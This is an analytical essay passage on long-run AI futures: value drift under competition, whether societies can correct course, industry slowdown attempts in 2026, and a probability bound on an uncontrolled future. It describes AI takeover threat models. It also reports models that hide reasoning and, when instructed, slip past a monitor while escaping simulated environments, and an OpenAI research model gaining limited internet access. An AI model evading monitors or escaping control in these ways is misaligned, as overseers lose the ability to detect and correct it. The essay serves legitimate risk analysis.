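The argument is that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least one lineage will want to spread as widely as possible. At first there is room for everyone, because the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy. Once other minds have claimed all of that, the Earth becomes one of the few things left to take. By then, the grabbiest lineages will own the most, and their descendants will tend to be grabby too. This could happen quickly, since minds that run hundreds or thousands of times faster than ours could fit centuries of change into a year.

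It isn't enough for the first AIs to be nice, because their successors have to stay nice. A human level of niceness isn't very reassuring either. Raemon mentions how the United States took land from Native Americans and how a stronger country prevented a weaker one from stopping opium sales to its people. The people responsible had ordinary human values and much more power than their victims.

Raemon calls this a moderately confident guess, with a great deal of uncertainty. The dates are the weakest part, because they depend on how fast AI could use up the solar system and how long the Earth would stay protected, and Raemon estimates neither. The conclusion about alignment is easier to defend. If nobody is in control and values can change, a good start doesn't guarantee a good result, which is why Raemon wants a permanent safeguard early in the takeoff.

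### Wouldn't AIs guard against drift?

If AIs care about people, they should also care whether their successors do. An AI could test each new version before giving it any power, and get rid of those whose values had changed. Assadi notes that AI could be much better at preserving values than human societies are. Digital error correction can preserve complicated information for a very long time, AIs needn't grow old and leave everything to heirs who disagree with them, and people or other AIs could reset a system whose values had drifted.

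How well this works depends on how the AIs are aligned. An AI that merely has values similar to ours might see nothing wrong with changing them a little, just as people often accept small changes in their own values. This works better with an AI that aims to do whatever a certain group of people would want after careful thought. If it became slightly worse at predicting their wishes, it could probably still predict that they'd want it to fix the problem. If it picked up a small new motive, its other goals would give it a reason to remove that motive while it was still weak. If it suddenly stopped caring about those people, other AIs would have a good chance of noticing.

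This is a strong reply to the story of slow drift because it stops small errors from building up. It fails if the monitoring AIs share the flaw they are looking for, or if the systems they monitor are clever enough to fool them. Christiano makes this point about influence-seekers, arguing that any defence against them has to understand more than they do.

The reply may also fail if monitoring is expensive. Suppose careful AIs spend enough on checks to grow 3% less per generation than careless ones. If the careless ones begin as 1% of the total, they reach half after about 150 generations. Everyone could afford the checks if everyone had to make them, but each owner may be tempted to skip them. Owners do have some reason to make them, because an AI whose values drift might misuse their property. But if the main danger is that drifted AIs will one day be numerous enough to seize power together,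 one more drifted AI makes little difference, and most of the harm falls on other people.

Competition might instead favour monitoring. A company with a thousand AIs that reliably share its goals has no office politics and little fraud. If that advantage is worth more than the 3%, the careful AIs grow faster and the problem disappears.

### Couldn't advanced agents agree to stop the race?

In the example of the 100 firms, an agreement to keep the precaution would leave every firm 190 better off. Superintelligent agents might be far better than people at reaching such agreements. They might inspect each other's code to see whether a promise was sincere, or jointly build a successor that pursued a compromise between their goals. It would be strange for such intelligent agents to waste most of the universe's resources on a race that none of them wanted. Assadi lists coordination as one of three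 possible ways out, along with a world government and a strong advantage for defenders.

Raemon accepts that superintelligent agents would probably coordinate and that this would count as a solution. But they have to do it while the agents that care about something worth preserving are still dominant. If they wait a year, many generations of copying and selection may have passed, and the agents that remain may have stopped caring. Some might still care about the same things as their ancestors but not mind if their successors didn't, so they wouldn't put any resources into an agreement to prevent that.

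In the earlier example with one generation a week, the growth-first agents would have about 3% of the total after six months and about 95% after three years. An agreement would still be possible at three years, but it would mostly preserve what those agents wanted.

Coordination could also succeed without helping people. AIs might easily agree on something simple, such as producing more and not attacking one another, but struggle to agree on what a good human life requires. Critch's companies are very good at making deals with each other. The reply therefore works only if agents that care about people take part in the agreement and have enough power to insist on terms that protect people.

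### Couldn't patient agents compete now and pursue their values later?

Selection erodes values because pursuing them uses resources that could have gone into growth. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and each can grow by 20% a year if it reinvests everything. One does, but the other spends a tenth of its gains on art and grows by 18%. After a century, the second agent has less than a fifth as much as the first.

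But an art lover who is patient enough can also reinvest everything and buy the art when the competition is over. Until then, they behave exactly like an agent that cares only about growth, so selection favors neither. If all agents were patient and far-sighted, competition would temporarily change what they did but not what they wanted.

This fails if the competition never ends, because the time to buy the art never comes. It also fails if agents can't pass on their values reliably, since a goal that has no effect on behaviour for a thousand generations could disappear without anyone noticing. And some agents will be too impatient to wait or too short-sighted to see why they should.

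An agent can't put off acting on some values until the competition ends. If it cares about the people alive today, it has to keep them alive throughout, because it can't bring them back afterwards. This might take very few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available to an AI. If sparing the Earth slowed an agent's growth by a billionth per generation, a rival that began with equal resources and didn't spare it would need about 4.6 billion generations to become 99 times as large as the agent.

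The estimate is reassuring only for agents that are able to plan for the long run. Redwood Research warns that a very small amount of concern for people might not save them from an AI that is effectively impatient, which could lose more than a millionth of everything it wants by waiting a month. It adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less likely to take over. An AI would also give up much more by sparing the Earth early on, when nearly all the mines, factories and power stations are here. Keeping its industry away from farms and cities then could substantially reduce its growth, and Critch thinks that ignoring human values would be a real advantage in this period. The danger from competition is therefore probably greatest before AI has expanded into space, while people and machines still need the same land and energy.

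## Would societies notice and correct course in time?

Most of the scenarios so far take years or decades, and in many of them people realise that something is wrong well before the end. Whether these scenarios lead to catastrophe depends on how well societies correct their mistakes. Optimists can point to a decent record, since people have made cars, factories and food much safer.

### Why there might be plenty of time

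The best-known optimistic case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades and with people still in charge. They argue that after someone invents a better AI method, companies have to turn it into products, and organisations have to change how they work to use them. Most benefits and harms come from use, so even a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory would affect the rest of the world gradually.

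The last step can take a long time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners had to work out how to redesign them around production lines.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

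Carelessness can also be bad for business. Cruise and Uber were less cautious with driverless cars than Waymo. Cruise lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Waymo became the market leader. But in older industries, such as meatpacking and steamboats, competition eroded safety until governments made companies pay for the harm they caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that regulators can do the same with AI, one industry at a time.

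Robin Hanson similarly argues that companies and states are already more powerful than any individual, and in some ways smarter, yet people mostly keep them under control without understanding their inner workings. If an organisation does harm, its victims can sue, its customers can leave, and other organisations can unite against it. Owners also have good reason to be careful, because if they lose control of an AI, they lose whatever they invested in it. Hanson thinks all this could fail if one small project suddenly outgrew the rest of the world, but otherwise he sees much less reason for society to worry. His argument works best when it is obvious who was harmed and who caused it, and less well in cases like that of the 100 firms, where each firm bears only a hundredth of the damage it causes.

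Boaz Barak adds in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that people learn about risks by using AI. He defends releasing each new model widely, known as iterative deployment, because millions of users will notice failures that a closed laboratory might miss. He also thinks current models tend to fail in ways related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction but not its spirit, rather than pretending to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, one AI can monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, but he expects to see warning signs first.

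### How quickly does AI spread in practice?

The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research and then far surpass people. In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it argued that they had looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. Doctors can open a chatbot today, even though their hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

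Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that widespread use can be shallow. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Both points are fair, but neither side measured how many decisions people no longer make themselves, which is the important figure for gradual disempowerment.

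A deeper disagreement is about who has to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project mainly worries about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users of their own models, and little regulation slows them down. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it needs separate treatment. This leaves a serious gap in the optimistic case, because governments are least likely to wait for each other in military competition.

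Slow adoption can also leave defenders behind attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can use AI. A criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to improve its defences. They therefore recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. After early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, people built safer browsers, paid experts to report flaws and fixed them faster, rather than restricting access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate for years.

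*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out some points on which the two sides agree. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that the next decade would not be normal if it brought AI that could learn, adapt and cooperate as well as the best humans. They also accepted that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. Barak mentions that by July 2026 an OpenAI model had refuted the 80-year-old planar unit-distance conjecture in geometry. This is evidence against relying on experts to foresee each development, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about adoption.

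### What correction requires

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell which car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will be more like cars and others more like social media.

People can generally correct a harm in time if they can see it, know its cause, and can still reverse it, and if someone able to act wants to. All these conditions held when California restricted Waymo in November 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the state barred the company's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

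The ozone agreement is a more impressive case because it required cooperation between governments. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Fairly few companies made these gases, and they could develop substitutes. Even so, 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a report for the United Nations, projects that Antarctic ozone won't recover until around 2066. The correction succeeded because the damage could still be reversed after a long delay.

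Climate policy has gone much worse even though scientists know the cause. Governments signed a convention on climate change in 1992, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. Almost every industry emits carbon dioxide, and a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone else. Some of the damage, such as the loss of ice sheets, can't be reversed within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Policy has probably reduced future warming, but the correction has been much slower than the problem required.

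Only a few companies build the leading AI models, so governments know whom to regulate, as they did with CFCs. But a large part of the population uses AI and benefits from it immediately, as with fossil fuels. As AI capabilities spread more widely, more people will have to agree to any restriction. That will make the problem more like climate change, and it can make mistakes harder to correct.

### Fast problems and slow responses

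Suppose a society takes four years to notice a problem, agree on its cause, pass a law and enforce it. In that time, a problem that doubles every five years grows about 1.7-fold (2^(4/5)), while one that doubles every year grows 16-fold.

| The problem doubles every | Growth during a one-year response | Growth during a four-year response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
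| 1 year | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 256-fold |

Suppose also that the society can cope with the problem until it reaches a size of 100. With the slower problem, people can wait until it reaches 57 to respond, when hardly anyone will doubt that it's serious. With the problem that doubles every year, they have to start when it reaches 6, when many reasonable people would still consider it minor and have little evidence to the contrary.

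The AI Futures Project compares this to the debate about COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the spread of the virus and expected a disaster. Others thought the forecast depended on too many unproven assumptions, and noted that most things don't change very fast most of the time. The AI Futures Project criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for reasoning like the second group, because they call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty is no reason to behave as if the risk were zero. But societies that act on every early warning will also respond to many false ones, and the burden of those responses adds up. The two sides agree on several measures that would be useful either way, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies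 to report incidents.

Societies can shorten their response times. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, and AI could help governments detect problems and draft laws. But if a problem doubles every year, a society would have to complete its whole response in less than ten months to limit the problem's growth to 1.7-fold. Some agencies can do that in an emergency, but countries almost never negotiate international treaties so quickly.

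### The point of no return

People can also lose the ability to recover from a harm before the harm appears. Imagine that 1,000 engineers know how to run a country's power grid without AI, and that 300 would be enough in an emergency. AI runs the grid so well that nobody replaces the 5% of engineers who leave each year. Their number drops below 300 in the 24th year. If training takes six years, the country has to start training replacements by about year 17, when it still has over 400 engineers and the grid works perfectly. If the AI first fails in year 30, people will discover the shortage 13 years too late to prevent it.

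(These numbers are invented, and the country could presumably train engineers after the failure. The loss would be permanent only if the failure also destroyed the means of rebuilding, or if whoever controlled the AI prevented it.)

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo describes how governments could neglect such hidden losses. Every visible crisis takes money and staff away from prevention. An economist who is good at forecasting long-term risks will eventually leave if emergencies keep interrupting the work. After enough crises, the government has no one left who can plan ahead, and rebuilding the team would take resources from the next emergency.

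In Sahoo's simulations, the decline in people's capacity to govern becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging automated decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures aren't forecasts, because they depend on the simulation's assumptions and not on measurements of any real government. The mechanism is plausible, though. Sahoo proposes countering it by setting aside a budget for prevention that can't be spent on emergencies, and by requiring people to make some important decisions themselves even if AI is faster.

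Some hidden losses are also easy to reveal if anyone looks for them. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a government could require engineers to run part of the grid without AI once a year. A failed drill would expose a shortage of skills while there was still time to fix it. It's less clear how to test for a loss of citizens' political influence, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has little reason to find out whether they could still remove it.

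### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these stories portray people as far too passive. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback loops that make the harm worse, when harm also provokes resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier groups did.

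People also respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not it's true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Beliefs about AI could have similarly large effects. Whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

Jedlička applies this idea to the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition. He argues that expecting such a point could itself cause an upheaval before AI reaches it, which he calls a "social singularity". The reaction must be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or a delayed regulation wouldn't count on their own. People frightened by a prediction of disaster could then prevent it, making the prediction false.

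This is a good reason to doubt that societies will slide quietly into disempowerment, but a much weaker reason to expect them to be safe. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A failed revolt could also strengthen those in power and delay change for decades. People whose jobs depend on AI might defend it against those who have lost theirs, and the conflict could turn violent. Jedlička also allows that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest and steer it. In Barak's "hot mess", a frightened government's reaction helps to start an arms race.

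Jedlička also objects that countries are too different to lose control in the same way. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. These differences could help, because other countries might learn from one country's mistake. But if cautious countries fall behind economically or militarily, they may have to copy the others, as foragers had to copy farmers.

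Resistance also has to come while employers still need workers, because strikes lose their force after that. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider open conflict and assume that automated security forces would contain a revolution. Neither side can say whether resistance would come before employers stop needing workers. Jedlička himself thinks events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. His criticism therefore makes a smooth version of gradual disempowerment seem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

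### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Some of the strongest demands to change course have come from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call.

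Amodei (2026) then outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Governments would require outside testing and could block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to examine the model, but it's far too short for a legislature to respond to what they find. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

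Companies have also acted on their own. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In this case the problem was visible, and a single company could fix it.

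Anthropic's decision in November was more unusual because no incident had prompted it. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the difference between the two delays is probably because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but even if it were five times too low, dangerous capabilities would arrive only about two weeks later at most.

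Coordinated pauses have difficulties too. Barak warns that if companies stopped training new models but could still sell existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Countries might do as much research as possible just below the permitted limit. Inspectors could struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, or training from ordinary use. Barak still thinks a verified pause should be an option, and wants more research on how to verify one.

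Some people want to correct course, but those who have said so most clearly can't do it alone. The US government could do much more, but it hasn't adopted Amodei's plan, and international competition would limit what even it could achieve.

Problems with AI may also be getting harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or other AIs can check it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

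These results weaken the case for expecting clear warning signs, although they aren't evidence that the models would try to escape or deceive anyone on their own, because the models were following instructions in the tests. Barak's argument depends on people being able to spot scheming when it first appears, and AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Unless better methods arrive soon, developers could have the most trouble detecting problems in the models most capable of causing them.

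## Can an uncontrolled future be ruled out?

Even people who see a problem coming may be unable to prevent it if whoever holds back first falls behind the rest. Assadi identifies three things that could end this kind of competition. A world government could forbid harmful practices that give an advantage. Powerful actors could agree to give those practices up. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that everyone could safely ignore their competitors. Assadi argues that if none of these happens, competition will determine the world's future.

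A future can be chosen and still contain plenty of competition. If a government sets up a market on purpose, or the leading powers strike a bargain that leaves all of them a little dissatisfied, somebody has chosen the result. Assadi also sets aside whether anyone could know enough to choose well for the distant future. Even with perfect knowledge, people would need a way to stop competing.

### A world government

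Assadi defines a world government as one with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force over all of human civilization, including any part of it in space. The historical evidence on whether to expect one is mixed. Bands of foragers gave way to small farming societies, then to empires such as Rome and China, and then to a world economy with one or a few superpowers. A single world state looks like the next step in that trend. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that pattern is at least as easy to extrapolate.

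Countries could voluntarily hand over power to a world government, as the American states did when they replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a federal constitution. Today's international bodies have little power to compel countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear energy from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't send in troops. A world government might also come from somewhere unexpected. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam.

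*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) is more confident. It reviews theories of international relations and concludes that some global system for settling disputes and preventing war is likely, probably within a few centuries. Some theorists expect countries that depend on one another to build stronger common institutions, and trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. The political scientist Alexander Wendt considers a world state inevitable, because nations and individuals will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and only a world state can enforce that recognition. He guesses it will take about 200 years. James Burnham made a similar prediction in 1947, arguing that nuclear weapons would bring either the destruction of civilization or a world empire, but neither has happened in the nearly 80 years since.

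John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, objects that states won't give up their sovereignty to institutions that powerful countries use as tools, and that oceans make it too hard to conquer the world by force. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyberweapons have made oceans less of an obstacle. They mostly don't answer the objection about sovereignty.

Conquest would become easier if one country's economy suddenly outgrew the others. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump could take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how one country or company could get ahead without a war, by capturing so much energy in space that it outgrows everyone else. But several countries might grow at once, and a poor country with the right weapons can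 deter a rich one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

### Agreement without a ruler

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource, such as a pasture, will ruin it unless a state steps in. The economist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities had managed shared resources without a state. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They needed no police, because a fisher who found somebody else in that day's spot had good reason to object.

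This worked because cheating was easy to see and had an obvious victim. A secret AI project might have neither feature. Ostrom also noted that mutual monitoring creates a problem of its own, since somebody has to make sure the monitors do their job.

Robin Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias' *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a good deal of coordination already happens without a world government, because elites around the world now share a culture and so their governments adopt similar policies. But he expects this culture to decay and others to replace it, because cultures improve by competing and a single one has no competitors. Guive Assadi doubts that there is a steady trend towards a shared elite culture. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he points out that closely related royal families ruled much of Europe just before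 the First World War.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

Some agreements fail because leaders are hot-headed or badly misjudge the consequences, and AI advisers might help with that. But rational leaders can also fail to reach agreement. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so both sides would do better to settle on its likely outcome without fighting.

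Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If both know that the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger country and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Asymmetric information can make such a deal impossible. If the stronger country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 70. If the weaker country believes its own chance is 60%, it will insist on at least 50. Together they demand at least 120, but the land is worth only 100. It is hard for them to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, because the relevant facts are often military secrets. For example, the United States would struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise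 attack without also helping an enemy find them. Cryptography might one day allow a country to prove one fact without revealing anything else, and reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. But technology might equally make people better at deceiving each other.

A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. Suppose the weaker country gives up 60% of the land, and this makes the stronger country 80% likely to win a later war. The stronger country can then demand at least 70% of the land, which leaves the weaker one with at most 30% and perhaps only 10%. Fighting straight away was worth as much to the weaker country as 30% of the land, so it has little reason to accept the first deal.

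Businesses solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can reliably enforce a contract between great powers. Countries could instead deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. They might also build machines together to enforce the treaty. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes two countries whose military and police AIs all put the treaty first. Each side would need a way to check the actual goals of the other's AIs.

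A 2015 programming contest showed how hard such checks can be. Entrants had to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked honest to expert judges but would mistake fake warheads for real ones, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. More rigorous programming languages might prevent that trick. But Assadi notes that if future AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard to read as a human brain. He therefore doubts the common view that advanced AIs will easily trust one another.

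Agreement would also be easier if people wanted more similar things or had less to fight over. Someone with a billion dollars gains little from a second billion and risks a lot by fighting for it, so a richer world might be more peaceful. But this argument depends on human psychology, and an AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible may never have enough. People might also come to share moral views, either because many of their disagreements turn out to be about facts or because careful reflection leads everyone to the same values. Assadi thinks this is possible but doubts it will happen.

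### When attack no longer pays

Some foragers, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, may have kept their way of life because they lived on remote islands that farmers couldn't reach for a long time. Assadi suggests that a strong advantage for defenders could protect whole societies in the same way. These societies could ban any AIs they chose, or work as little as they liked, without worrying that a more competitive neighbour would take their land.

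Space might provide this kind of isolation. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Before then, defenders may benefit from seeing attackers while they are still far away. But a small, fast projectile could come from any direction, badly damage a planet, and leave the victim unsure whom to retaliate against. Assadi has no firm view on which side would have the advantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, is surprised by how confident some people are that defenders would win. One commenter on the talk put the chance of defenders winning at about 80%.

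Isolation also doesn't stop competition within each group of galaxies. Even if nobody could take a star from its owner, the colonists most eager to expand might claim most of the stars first. A strong defence therefore protects a chosen future only if the people who want one already hold enough stars when that defence takes effect, or can claim new ones as fast as their rivals.

### The inequality

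Let U be an uncontrolled future, G a world government, C strong coordination and D a strong advantage for defence. Assadi's argument then gives a lower bound:

P(U) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C).

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of an uncontrolled future is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that defence has no strong advantage given both of those conditions. This is a lower bound because a world government or an agreement could exist and still fail to control the future. Assadi means only the kind of uncontrolled future that competition causes, so aimless drift could raise the total probability.

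| View | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defence, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts all three | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Even odds on each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Fairly confident in all three | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Almost certain of a world government | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1% |

These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that dismissing an uncontrolled future requires being very confident in one way of escaping it or fairly confident in all three. Assadi's own inputs, which he did not list in the interview, produce a lower bound of about one tenth.

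The events in the formula also affect one another. If distrust between great powers prevents a world government, it will probably make strong agreements harder too, which raises the second factor. But a strong defence makes conquest difficult, so if there is no world government, defence is more likely to have the advantage, which lowers the third factor. Estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them could therefore give a result that is too high or too low.

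Humanity might also go extinct, or an AI might seize power, before competition has had its full effect. Assadi corrects for this by multiplying the result by the probability that neither happens first. If there is a 20% chance that one of them does, the 34% falls to about 27%.

The three inputs then have to describe worlds that avoid an early catastrophe, which can change their values a lot. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would reduce the risk of extinction by preventing great-power wars and arms races. Suppose that 50 out of 100 possible worlds get a world government in time, and that early catastrophe strikes 10% of those and 50% of the others. That leaves 45 worlds with a world government and 25 without one. The first factor should then be 25/70, or about 0.36, rather than the 0.5 it would be across all 100 worlds.

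### Other ways out

The bound is valid only if Assadi's list is complete. An independent fourth escape with a 50% chance of working would lower the 34% to 17%.

Patient agents who compete now and pursue their values later must still become safe from their rivals eventually, which takes one of the escapes that Assadi already lists. A better candidate for a new escape is that different groups might want such different things that they never get in each other's way. The interviewer imagined aliens who care only about a chemical that people have no use for. That could happen, but most ambitious goals require energy and matter, so the groups pursuing them would still have resources to fight over.

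Carlsmith points out a different weakness: coordination may fail against some rivals. An AI that wants paperclips might agree to stop burning resources in a race through space, because it would then have more left for paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts this AI with "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody can offer them a deal because they value the race itself. Others would have to prevent anyone from creating them, or restrain them by force. This doesn't invalidate Assadi's lower bound, but it suggests that the true probability could be well above it, since an agreement among everyone who wants one may not be enough.

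### How long an escape has to last

A world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. If it then broke up into competing states, competition could shape nearly everything that followed. So it matters whether "no world government" means that none ever forms or that none lasts.

If "no world government" means that none ever forms, the inequality holds, but it leaves out every future in which one forms and later collapses. If it means that none lasts forever, the first factor is much higher, but the inequality can fail because several temporary escapes might follow one another. For example, a world government might last just long enough to divide space among its members, and a strong defence could then protect each share. Forethought describes how leaders might extend even brief control. If they are secure for 10 years, they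 could use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for another 40. The safest reading is therefore that no escape ever begins, even though this gives a lower number.

An uncontrolled future might be temporary too. Assadi says in the interview that the multiplication should include only irreversible cases. He thinks people might get stuck in an uncontrolled future if competition changed what they wanted or if technology stopped changing, but neither is certain to happen. If half of uncontrolled futures were reversible, the bound of 34% would fall to 17%.

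### Could competition produce something people would have chosen?

Competition created human kindness, so perhaps it could create kindness again. Beren (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that groups whose members cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, and that much of what we call morality developed to support cooperation and punish cheats. Competition also doesn't have to make everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many kinds survive, partly because when one kind becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

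Beren thinks this process requires competitors with roughly equal power and something to gain from trade. They must also be able to communicate, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated, because someone who will never see you again has less reason to treat you well. Finally, they can't be too intelligent. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every consequence of stealing, whereas a sufficiently intelligent AI might calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it. Beren acknowledges that AIs may not meet several of these conditions.

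This is a good argument against assuming that competition destroys all values, but a weaker one for expecting a future that people would have chosen. AIs of equal strength could treat one another well and still neglect humans, who would have little to offer them. Early farmers cooperated too, but most foragers would probably have rejected the farmers' way of life.

It's also unclear whether the future would count as uncontrolled if competition happened to produce what people would have chosen. Assadi's definition requires a direction that almost no one would have chosen, which excludes this case, but in the interview he says he cares mainly about whether people could choose at all. If competition had a 10% chance of producing such a result, applying the definition would lower the bound from 34% to 30%.

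### What a bound built on guesses can show

Assadi himself calls the multiplication "kind of goofy", and nobody has data on how often planets form world governments. If we know only that each factor is between 0.2 and 0.8, the bound could be anything from 0.8% to 51%, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast.

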